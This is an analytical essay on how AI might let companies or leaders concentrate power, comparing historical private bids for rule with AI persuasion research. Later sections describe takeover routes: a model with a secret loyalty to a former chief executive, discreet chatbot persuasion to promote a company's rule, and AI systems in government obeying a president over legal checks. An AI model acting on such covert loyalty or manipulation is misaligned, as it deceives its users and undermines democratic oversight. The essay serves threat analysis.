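A ruler who lives on taxes has a selfish reason to keep people productive and willing to pay. Political scientists argue that rentier states, which live largely on income from a resource such as oil, have less of this incentive. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, and better-educated workers earn an extra $5 billion as a result. If it taxes those extra earnings at 30%, it gets $1.5 billion back. But suppose machines do most of the work, so the same schools raise wages by only $1 billion. The government then gets back $300 million and loses $700 million, so it will pay for the schools only if it wants them for some other reason.

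In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse". They argue that once AI can replace most workers, states will get their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and companies will no longer need employees. States and companies will then have less reason to invest in people, who will lose the bargaining power that their work and taxes gave them. They expect this curse to be worse than the one oil causes, because oil runs out and AI keeps improving. Rich countries are still a long way from this. Corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022, whereas oil provides about three-quarters of Saudi Arabia's.

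The evidence from oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on resources did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and began to keep most of the income. If they are right, an intelligence curse would depend heavily on who collects the profits of AI. A ruler who owned the data centres would be in the position of an oil monarch, while one who taxed five AI companies would need ordinary citizens less but would rely more on those companies, which would have considerable power to bargain with him.

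Rulers with similar oil incomes have also treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such concessions may not last, and that AI surveillance and drones could remove that fear. Their argument therefore depends on AI replacing soldiers and police as well as taxpayers.

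Norway avoided the resource curse, and Drago and Laine credit the strong democracy it had before it found oil. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse: an essay series*, one reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The reader also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving, leaving a few people in stable control of similar systems. AI companies also need customers, and most of today's business customers sell to the public, directly or through other businesses. Drago and Laine expect companies and states to trade increasingly with each other instead, but a ruler who let his citizens become poor before that happened would reduce his own income.

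Even an oil state depends on the people who produce the oil. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, production fell from nearly six million barrels a day to a fraction of that, and the Shah fled the country in January 1979. A ruler who relied on AI would be vulnerable to the same kind of strike as long as his data centres and power stations needed human technicians.

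## How private fortunes have fared as a route to rule

Rich people have been trying to use their wealth to gain political control for more than two thousand years. This section compares the best-known attempts by what the actor already had, what was missing, who supplied it, and how the venture ended. The actor usually lacked a lawful claim to command or the obedience of enough soldiers. A state usually supplied what was missing, and could later take it back.

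### Crassus and the Roman tax companies

Marcus Crassus, the richest Roman of the first century BC, used to say that no one was rich unless he could support an army out of his own property. Plutarch, in *Life of Crassus*, puts his wealth at 7,100 talents before his last campaign, up from 300 at most when he started out. Crassus bought the estates of men whom the dictator Sulla had put to death, and burning houses that their frightened owners sold cheaply. He also kept more than 500 slaves who were architects and builders.

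Crassus's boast that he could support an army from his fortune was roughly true. He had about 7,100 talents, or 42.6 million denarii at 6,000 denarii to the talent. A year's pay for 10,000 soldiers in the second century BC was 1.2 million denarii, according to *Law and Finance “at the Origin”* (Malmendier, 2009). If his property earned 6% a year, which is a guess, the income would have paid about 21,000 men, or roughly four legions. Plutarch objected that nobody can know in advance what a war will cost.

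Crassus could pay an army but had no right to command one until the state gave him that authority. In 72 BC, after Spartacus's slave army had beaten both consuls, the Senate chose Crassus to take over the war. At home he gained influence by lending money without interest and by defending people in court when more famous advocates refused. He also guaranteed 830 talents of Julius Caesar's debts, nearly 12% of Crassus's own later fortune. Plutarch thought this kind of help made Crassus as influential as Pompey, Rome's most successful general of the time.

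Around 60 BC Caesar, Crassus and Pompey formed an alliance. Caesar got a command in Gaul, where years of victories gave him a devoted army. Crassus got Syria and invaded the Parthian empire from there, but the Parthians destroyed his army at Carrhae in 53 BC. His surviving soldiers insisted that he accept an offer of talks, and the Parthians killed him at the meeting. In 49 BC Caesar, who had once been in debt, marched on Rome and made himself its ruler.

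Companies of rich Romans had more direct power over ordinary people than Crassus usually did. Malmendier explains that Romans under the Republic distrusted permanent officials and never built a large bureaucracy. Instead, the state auctioned contracts, usually for five years, to supply the army, build aqueducts and collect taxes. A company that won a tax contract promised the treasury a fixed sum and kept whatever it collected above that. The customs law for the province of Asia, now western Turkey, mentions more than 30 collection points. Armed guards worked at such posts, and governors sometimes lent the companies soldiers, as Devereaux notes in A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry.

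The tax companies could collect only because Rome had conquered the provinces. In Archaeology's *Filling the Coffers*, the historian Peter Fibiger Bang calls the taxes a price that communities paid for being subjugated. In Rome itself, the companies had influence but not command. In 92 BC, a jury from the same wealthy class as the companies' members convicted Publius Rutilius Rufus of extortion in Asia, although he had tried to protect its people from the tax collectors. But the companies could not stop the emperors from setting up an official tax administration, which took over collecting the main taxes.

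### The Medici and Francesco Sforza

The Medici of Florence are probably the most famous family to have used a banking fortune to become rulers. In 1433 rival families imprisoned the head of the bank, Cosimo de' Medici, who reportedly bribed the leader of the government to exile him instead of killing him. He returned a year later, when his friends controlled the government. Florence filled its offices by drawing names from bags. Cosimo rarely held high office himself, but his allies decided which names went in.

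Cosimo had money and allies but few soldiers. Francesco Sforza was a condottiere, a commander who hired out his own army to Italian states, and he was often short of cash. He had married the only child of the Duke of Milan. When the duke died in 1447 without a male heir, Milan's citizens declared a republic and hired Sforza to defend it against Venice, but in 1448 he changed sides and blockaded the city. Cosimo lent him money, and in early 1450 hungry crowds overthrew the republic and let in Sforza, whose soldiers brought bread. In return, when opposition to the Medici grew in 1458, Sforza sent troops to Florence, and a public assembly surrounded by soldiers approved the changes that the family's allies wanted.

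The Medici governed in this way for 60 years. In 1494 Cosimo's great-grandson surrendered Florence's main fortresses to an invading French army, and the city drove the family out. The Medici bank, already failing, collapsed. Spanish troops restored the family in 1512. After the city expelled them again, the army of Emperor Charles V besieged it for ten months on behalf of a Medici pope. Alessandro de' Medici became duke in 1532, and the family ruled until 1737.

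The Medici became hereditary rulers with the help of the papacy and a foreign army, almost 40 years after they lost their bank. Their wealth still mattered, because it had helped make one of them a cardinal at 13, and he later became the first Medici pope.

### Companies with armies

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, use the term "company-state" for investor-owned trading companies that had many of a government's powers. The English East India Company received its charter in 1600 and the Dutch East India Company (VOC) in 1602. Each had a monopoly on its country's trade with Asia and could make war and peace with non-European rulers, collect taxes, mint coins and try criminals.

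Both companies used these powers extensively. In the seventeenth century the VOC had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas, and by the late eighteenth century its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. The English company relied more on deals with the Mughal emperors until their power declined. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it used the revenue to pay for more soldiers, who conquered more people to tax. It eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population. In the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, so Devereaux's figure of more than 25,000 at its height is far too low.

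Conquest hurt the trading companies' finances. Phillips and Sharman report that for most of the eighteenth century the Dutch East India Company (VOC) spent more on running its territories than it earned from trade. A new Dutch government nationalised it in 1796, and it ceased to exist at the end of 1799. The English East India Company needed a £1.4 million government loan in 1773, three years after a terrible famine in Bengal, and had to accept closer supervision in return. It still had influence in Parliament, where in 1783 it helped defeat a bill that would have put it under government commissioners, and the ministry that had proposed the bill fell. But the next government passed a milder version within a year, and Parliament ended the company's trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833.

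In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in the company's Bengal army rebelled, and Britain sent its own troops to help suppress them. Parliament transferred India to the Crown in 1858 and dissolved the company in 1874. Devereaux points out that neither company used force to resist. The English company had a large army, but its soldiers were thousands of miles from London, many had just rebelled against it, and their officers were British subjects who could keep their careers under the Crown. The shareholders also had little reason to fight, because Parliament had guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian taxes. In 1859 thousands of the company's European soldiers protested against their transfer, but they wanted a bounty or a discharge rather than the company's return.

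In the late nineteenth century, European governments tried the model again. Cecil Rhodes had a diamond fortune and a disputed mining concession from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, in what is now Zimbabwe. Britain gave his British South Africa Company a charter in 1889, and the company occupied the country with its own police and settlers. At the end of 1895 its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led about 500 men into the neighbouring Transvaal republic, expecting an uprising that did not happen. He surrendered within days. With so many of the company's police gone, the Ndebele rebelled, and the company needed British troops to survive. It governed until 1923 and paid no dividend during that time.

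William Walker, an American lawyer and journalist, had much less money than Rhodes and no charter. In 1855 he landed in Nicaragua with fewer than 60 men, at the invitation of one side in a civil war. He captured a steamer from an American company that carried passengers across the country, and used it to take the rival side's capital by surprise. The company's ships then brought him recruits from the United States. He became president in 1856 after a rigged election. But he had cancelled the company's charter and given its property to rivals of its leading investor, Cornelius Vanderbilt. Vanderbilt stopped the ships and helped Costa Rica seize the river steamers. Walker surrendered to an American naval officer in May 1857, cut off from recruits and surrounded by the armies of neighbouring states. A Honduran firing squad shot him after he tried to return in 1860.

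### Businessmen and mercenaries in recent states

Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained control of the Russian oil company Yukos in the mid-1990s, when his bank paid about $310 million for 78% of it in auctions that the bank helped to run. By 2003 he was Russia's richest man and was funding opposition parties. President Vladimir Putin had reportedly told business leaders in 2000 that they could keep their property if they stayed out of politics. In October 2003 armed agents boarded Khodorkovsky's plane in Siberia and arrested him, and he spent ten years in custody. After the arrest, the government claimed more than $20 billion in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main oil fields, which the state company Rosneft soon owned.

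Jack Ma, who founded the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, challenged the state only with a speech. In October 2020 he accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. His payments company, Ant, was due to sell about $34 billion of shares soon afterwards, but regulators stopped the sale two days before trading was to begin. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, and in 2021 the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. In 2023 his share of the votes in Ant fell from over 50% to about 6%.

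Neither man had soldiers, and there is no good evidence that either was trying to take over the state. Their cases show how quickly a strong government can bring down a very rich man, but not how an attempt to seize power would go.

In March 2004 a group of mercenaries and investors tried to replace the president of Equatorial Guinea, a small country with large oil revenues. Their leader, the former British officer Simon Mann, planned to fly about 70 men there and install an exiled politician. Mann had ordered weapons from Zimbabwe's state arms manufacturer, but when the plane landed in Harare to collect them, the authorities arrested everyone on board. Police in Equatorial Guinea arrested the advance party. South African intelligence had known about the plot beforehand. Mark Thatcher, the son of a former British prime minister, later admitted in a South African court that he had helped pay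 for a helicopter.

Yevgeny Prigozhin got much further because he already had an army. His Wagner Group had fought for Russia in Ukraine, partly with convicts the state let him recruit from prisons. In June 2023, after the defence ministry ordered fighters like his to sign contracts with it, he seized the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. The column shot down several aircraft and came within about 200 kilometres of the capital.

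Few soldiers tried to stop the column, but no significant unit joined it. Officers seem to have been waiting to see who would win, which is the coordination problem that decides coups. Prigozhin turned back within a day, under a deal that let him go to Belarus. Putin then said that the state had paid Wagner about $1 billion over the previous year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny. Wagner was private mainly in name, since the Russian state supplied its money, weapons and recruits.

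### Why states usually kept the upper hand

| Actor | Already held | Lacked | Who supplied it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crassus | A huge fortune | Military command | The Roman state | Died on campaign |
| Roman tax companies | Capital and staff | Legal authority and soldiers | The Roman state | Lost the main tax contracts |
| Medici | A bank and political allies | Soldiers | Milan, then Spain and the emperor | Became dukes |
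| Sforza | An army | Money and a claim to Milan | Cosimo de' Medici and his wife's family | Became duke |
| East India companies | Capital and ships | The right to trade, fight and tax | Home governments and Asian rulers | Ruled until their states took over |
| British South Africa Company | Mining money and a concession | A charter and reinforcements | Britain | Ruled for about 33 years |
| Walker | A few dozen armed men | Allies, ships and recruits | A Nicaraguan faction and a shipping company | Held the presidency for ten months |
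| Khodorkovsky and Ma | Large companies | Protection from the state | Nobody | Lost control of their companies |
| Equatorial Guinea plotters | Investors' money and about 70 men | Weapons and secrecy | Nobody | Went to prison |
| Prigozhin | Thousands of soldiers | Support from the regular army | Nobody | Died two months later |

Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states arose because early modern governments wanted overseas empires but had neither the money nor the officials to run them. A company could raise money for decades instead of for a single voyage, and it could protect its own ships, which cost less than hiring protection. It was also better than a government at controlling people who were months away by sea. Portugal sent officials to Asia for three years at a time, and many spent those years enriching themselves at the king's expense. The English East India Company let its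 employees trade on their own account, which gave them a reason to make its business succeed.

However, a weak state was not enough for these companies to succeed. The French, Danish and Portuguese kings created similar companies but refused to give investors real control. France promised its investors a secure monopoly and safe capital, then broke every promise. The successful companies came from two countries whose governments had little reach overseas but mostly honoured their agreements at home.

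States later built professional civil services and learned to rule distant territories themselves, while wars between European powers spread across the world and raised the companies' costs. In their book *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Phillips and Sharman say the companies lost legitimacy as well as usefulness, as people came to see government as public and business as private. Their article gives changing ideas less weight, because governments chartered new company-states in the late nineteenth century and these failed for practical reasons.

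Devereaux stresses that states created these companies and would go to war to protect their trade. He concludes that they are tools of empires with limited capacity and do not come to dominate the states that create them. His conclusion fits the trading companies well and the British South Africa Company even better. It doesn't cover Sforza, who owned his army before he had a state, or the Medici, who gradually took over the republic they lived in.

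In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchs as people whose power comes from concentrated wealth, and argues that their main political aim is to defend that wealth. He describes four ways they do this. Warring oligarchs each have their own armed men and territory. Ruling oligarchs govern together and partly disarm. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler overpowers the rest and protects their property as long as it suits him. In a civil oligarchy, an impersonal state enforces property rights by law, and all the oligarchs are disarmed.

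The change from private armies to legal protection was a bargain. In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), Winters says that the rich gave up their weapons because the state protected them from the poor, each other and its own officials. He adds that they rearm when states fail to protect their property. Khodorkovsky's Russia resembles a sultanistic oligarchy, in which the ruler can withdraw his protection at any time. The bargain also helps explain why the East India Company's shareholders accepted a guaranteed dividend instead of fighting for an empire.

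Winters's theory predicts that billionaires in a country with reliable courts will hire lawyers rather than soldiers to protect their property. It explains less about people who want power for its own sake. Crassus, for example, was already rich when he invaded Parthia, and the war did nothing to make his property safer.

### How far to trust the record

These cases are a poor sample because they are the famous ones. Suppose 100 private adventurers tried to seize territory and ten succeeded. If people remember all ten successes but only 20 of the 90 failures, the success rate appears to be one in three. But if nine of the winners founded dynasties and historians now list them as kings, a reader who looks up private adventurers will find one success and 20 failures, a rate of about 5%. The true rate in this example is 10%, so the two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which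 is larger in the real record.

When private adventurers win power, historians often reclassify them as rulers or conquerors. Norman knights came to southern Italy in the eleventh century as hired soldiers, and by 1130 one of their descendants was King of Sicily. Cortés and Pizarro led largely private expeditions, though people remember them as conquerors for Spain. James Brooke, an Englishman who inherited £30,000, bought an armed schooner and sailed to Borneo in 1839. He helped the Sultan of Brunei's governor put down a rebellion and became Rajah of Sarawak in 1841. His family ruled there for a century, until the Japanese invasion of 1941. Brooke succeeded in a place where the existing ruler was weak, and he later had help from the British navy.

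Bidzina Ivanishvili's career shows that wealth can still lead to rule in a small modern state. He made a fortune in Russia that Forbes put at about $6.4 billion in 2012, well over a third of Georgia's annual output. That year he founded a party, won the parliamentary election and became prime minister. Winning gave him control of the state's army, so he didn't need a private one. He resigned after about a year, but his party was still in office in 2025, and many observers believe he continued to direct it.

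Most rich people never try to rule, perhaps because they expect to fail or already have what they want. According to Prospect, Winters estimates that Rome's 600 richest men were on average 16,000 times as wealthy as ordinary people in the empire, and that the equivalent figure for the United States in 2024 was 136,000. Yet no American billionaire commands an army. In *Beyond Elites*, a 2025 interview with FORO, Winters says most oligarchs have understood that visibility is risky, because people who resent being dominated then know whom to blame.

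Rich people can influence a government very effectively without ruling it. In 1921 Americans with incomes above $1 million filed tax returns at only 10% of the 1916 rate, according to Winters in The American Interest. Congress cut their taxes in 1921, 1924 and 1926, and they began to file again. The recession of 1920–21 and legal tax avoidance probably explain part of the fall, but Winters makes a good case that the government gave in to people it found too expensive to pursue. The record of failed takeovers therefore understates what money can achieve for people who want favourable laws. It is also weak evidence of how someone with a great fortune and a real army would fare today, because hardly anyone has had both.

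### Which of these limits AI could change

In several cases the decisive obstacle was that people refused to help. Russian officers did not join Prigozhin, and the East India Company's own soldiers rebelled. Obedient machines would make this less of an obstacle, but the state that supplied Wagner would have had even more reason to deny such machines to Prigozhin.

The Equatorial Guinea plan also depended on soldiers, pilots, arms dealers and investors, any of whom could have revealed it. Expert-level AI could do the planning and much of the paperwork with fewer people. But the authorities arrested Mann while he was collecting weapons, a task software could not have done for him.

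States also limited private fortunes through their greater force and their recognised right to use it. Russia arrested Khodorkovsky, China stopped Ant's share sale, and Britain abolished the East India Company by passing a law. AI would probably strengthen governments here by helping them follow money, read company records and detect illegal purchases. It could also give them the advantage that Phillips and Sharman attribute to the trading companies. A government with obedient software would find it much easier to control distant officials and would have less need of a company to do it.

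The same theory suggests that a state that could not build or run the best AI systems might hand over intelligence, tax collection or defence to a company that could, much as European rulers handed over their business in Asia. The company could then gain knowledge and powers that officials would struggle to take back. The comparison is imperfect because the East India Company's army was months from London by sea, while police can reach an AI company's offices and many of its data centres within hours.

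A government might find it easier to seize an AI company than to run it. Rosneft could run Yukos's oil fields with the same wells and engineers. A government that seized an AI company would need its staff, and would also need to know that the models would follow its instructions. If a model had a secret loyalty to the company's former chief executive, the government might use it in the army or the tax office without knowing about that loyalty.

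## Legitimacy, and whether AI persuasion can produce it

Parliament took over the East India Company's army in 1858 without fighting the company, partly because the officers accepted that Parliament had the right to do it. An actor with the best AI model and plenty of money would have no such right unless he already held a recognised office. AI might still be able to persuade people that he was entitled to rule.

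### What legitimacy does for a ruler

Legitimacy reduces the amount of force a ruler needs. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and each police officer can deal with 50 people a year who refuse to obey. If 99% of adults comply willingly, the ruler needs 10,000 officers. If only 80% comply, he needs 200,000. Quinlivan calculated in 1995 that the United States had between two and three police officers per 1,000 people. In Northern Ireland, where many Catholics rejected British rule, Britain had kept about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000. Some of that difference reflects the strength of armed groups there rather than ordinary people's unwillingness to obey.

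The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in the 1980s. Those who thought the police and courts deserved obedience reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. But he asked mostly about minor offences such as speeding and littering, so his findings are weak evidence about whether people would obey a usurper.

Officials also rely on legitimacy to decide whose orders to follow. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law one evening and sent soldiers to parliament. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of members demanded it. Within three hours, 190 members had got into the building and voted unanimously to demand it. The soldiers left, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. He was still commander-in-chief, but his officers could see that the law supported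 parliament.

Opponents can rally around someone with a better claim to rule. Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow and refused to leave office. Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and neighbouring states sent troops to support him as the lawful president. The head of the Gambian army said his men would not fight them, and Jammeh went into exile in January 2017.

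### Where legitimacy comes from

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber described three pure types of legitimate rule. Traditional rule rests on custom, as a hereditary king's does. Charismatic rule rests on personal devotion to someone who seems extraordinary, such as a prophet or a great demagogue. Legal rule rests on the belief that its rules are valid, and people obey whoever holds office under them. Weber added that fear and hope of reward are also strong reasons to obey.

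The head of an AI company can't acquire traditional authority in a few years. He might acquire charisma, but his followers could lose faith in him after a failure. Legal authority is the quickest to obtain because it comes with the office. Someone who wins an election commands the army from the day he is sworn in, even if nearly half the voters dislike him.

*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) attributes the survival of autocracies to legitimation, repression and co-optation (giving potential rivals a stake in the regime). Gerschewski's *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* matches each pillar to a threat. Rulers legitimise their rule to control ordinary citizens, repress the opposition so that it can't organise, and co-opt members of the elite. A ruler who is weak in one pillar may be able to rely more on the others. Hans Lueders and Aurel Croissant tested the theory in 2014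 and found that it explained little about which autocracies with competitive elections survived, though other researchers disputed how they had measured the pillars.

Legitimacy is particularly hard to measure because people in a dictatorship may lie to pollsters. A 2024 study by Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the government when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% when the survey method hid each person's answer.

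### Elected leaders and outsiders

An elected leader starts with legal authority and can use it to remove the limits on his power. This has become a common way for democracies to fail. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that coups ended 64% of the democracies that failed between 1946 and 1999. Between 2000 and 2010, coups and gradual takeovers by elected leaders each accounted for about 40% of failures. Milan Svolik, using a different measure of democratic failure, reported in 2019 that executive takeovers made up about four in five breakdowns since 2000. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, who also counted declines that stopped short of breakdown, found that elected incumbents led nearly 70% of recent declines that began in democracies.

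These studies differ on when a democracy has failed, which is hard to date when the change is gradual. They also predate a run of military coups against elected governments, including those in Mali in 2020, Myanmar in 2021 and Niger in 2023.

El Salvador shows how a gradual takeover can work. Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019 with 53% of the vote, and his party won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature in 2021. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional court. The replacement judges ruled that Bukele could run again, although the constitution appeared to forbid it. He won about 85% of the vote in 2024, helped by a steep fall in murders, and in 2025 the legislature abolished limits on re-election. Army officers never had to choose between orders from two rival governments.

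Voters may do little to stop a leader they like. In an experiment published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates. A candidate who took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings, lost only about 12% of his share of the vote.

Forethought imagines an elected president who uses his popularity to automate the government. He announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, put his directives first and do only minimal checks on whether his orders are legal. Officials resign and newspapers object, but the courts permit the plan. The president uses his legitimacy to build a workforce that would still obey him if he lost that legitimacy.

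Outsiders usually have to draw legitimacy from an established source. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in 2014 that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting regimes, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. Many soldiers who seize power now promise an election, which reassures foreign donors and gives citizens a reason to wait. An AI company's chief executive could make the same promise, but would have no military rank or constitutional office to justify governing until the election.

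### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion by AI. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, discussing a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade. On average, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

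The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point. About 30% of the factual claims made by the most persuasive combinations were false or misleading, compared with 16% on average.

Other experiments tested whether AI could change people's preference for a candidate. In one, described in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), researchers recruited more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports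 that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

Unlike these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, AI systems and human persuaders argued for the same British policies by text, without telling participants whether they were human or AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The study offered cash prizes of up to £1,000.

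| Human persuaders | Opinion change compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

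Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted 2,782 participants in the policy experiments again, typically after ten months. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

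Changing people's opinions may not change their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. AI may therefore be more useful to a leader with an existing movement than to an outsider without supporters.

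### From a changed opinion to an accepted ruler

Getting people's attention is probably the biggest practical obstacle. The conversations in the 2026 comparison with experts lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. If an actor persuaded 5% of a country's adults to have such a conversation, and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points. At the rate of decay in the follow-up, 0.1 points of that shift would remain ten months later. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not test this.

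An AI company has an advantage here because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and many ask about politics without being invited to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A company that openly used its chatbot to promote its own rule would risk losing customers to competitors, so it would do better to influence people slowly and discreetly.

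The people in these experiments heard from one side at a time. In a real struggle for power, opponents would respond, and they might have good AI too. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose more persuasive replies, and it became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o released in 2024. An actor could avoid this competition by censoring opponents, but he would need control of the media and communications networks. Persuasion would therefore be most effective for someone who had already taken over much of the state.

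Distrust of whoever is behind the AI is another obstacle. There is little evidence that distrust of AI itself protects people from being persuaded. Waldron reports that participants in the candidate experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and it still persuaded them. But they had no reason to think the researchers wanted to rule them.

Polls suggest that an AI company would start from a weak position. In a Pew Research Center report published in April 2025, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. In a Gallup poll that summer, 24% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 62% for the military and 10% for Congress. Pew found in September 2025 that 17% of Americans trusted the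 federal government to do what is right most of the time. In a survey that the public relations firm Edelman published in early 2025, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

People can distrust a government and still accept its right to rule. Americans who despise Congress mostly still obey its laws, because they believe in the rules by which its members won office. They would have no such reason to obey a distrusted company that took power. The poll results might worry a civilian government more if its rival were the army rather than a company.

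Group loyalties also limit persuasion. The chatbots arguing for Harris or Trump had much smaller effects than those in Canada and Poland, perhaps because American voters had firmer views of two familiar candidates. The largest effect in these experiments came from conversations about legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Few people base their political identity on that issue. Accepting a new ruler is much more like choosing a president than deciding on drug policy, and it may also mean breaking with family and friends.

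Private persuasion also has the weakness that Singh saw in Twitter. People can't tell who else has received the message, whereas elections, oaths and court rulings are public. Even if a chatbot convinced a million citizens that a new ruler was legitimate, officers and officials who expected others to resist might still refuse to help him.

More capable AI might overcome some of these limits. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, another ten points would take about two million times as much. However, better training methods raised persuasiveness faster, and a superhuman AI might run whole campaigns, with allies and staged events, instead of relying on text conversations. No existing experiment can show how well that would work.

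### Whether force can do without legitimacy

If machines could enforce every order and replace strikers, as Forethought thinks they might, a ruler might not need anyone to believe he was entitled to rule. Tax collection gives some support to the idea that automatic enforcement can replace willingness to obey. The IRS estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of wages, from which employers withhold tax, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports to it. People presumably think the government equally legitimate in both cases.

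Rulers can also use propaganda to discourage people without convincing them. Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students and reported in 2015 that those more exposed to state propaganda were no more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it was strong and less willing to join protests. AI could produce such propaganda cheaply, and it would work even if everyone knew who had made it.

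Many political scientists nevertheless think that rule by fear is brittle, because people hide their opposition until others show theirs. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Imagine ten citizens who each protest only if enough others are already protesting. One needs no others, two need 2, and the rest need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Only the first person protests. But if one of those who needed 2 becomes slightly angrier and needs only 1, that person joins, and then everyone else follows except the one who needs 10, which makes nine protesters.

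Syria's government collapsed in a similar way. The Assad family had ruled for more than 50 years, largely through fear, when rebels attacked in late November 2024. Many soldiers abandoned their posts, and Damascus fell in less than two weeks. Few soldiers thought the government was worth dying for, though low pay and too little help from Russia and Iran also weakened the army.

Myanmar's army has done better without legitimacy, but its control is limited. After it overthrew the elected government in February 2021, hundreds of thousands of public employees went on strike and armed resistance spread. The generals kept the capital and the largest cities, but a BBC study in late 2024 found that they fully controlled only 21% of the country's territory.

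Both collapses and stalemates of this kind depend heavily on human enforcers. In Kuran's example, nine protesters matter because soldiers may join them or refuse to shoot. Machines that always obey would not desert as a crowd grew, so a fully automated regime could survive even if everyone hated it and knew that everyone else did too. The argument that illegitimate rule is brittle is therefore strong for the partly automated armies and governments of the near future, but much weaker for a ruler whose machines can fight, govern and do their own repairs.

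Such a ruler would still have a problem with succession. Under legal or traditional rules, people know who takes over when a ruler dies, but a force loyal to one man needs an instruction about whom to obey next. His relatives and advisers would have good reason to fight over that instruction, or to alter it while he was alive. He could tell the machines to follow his stated goals forever, which Forethought considers possible, but people would still disagree about who could correct the machines if they misunderstood those goals.

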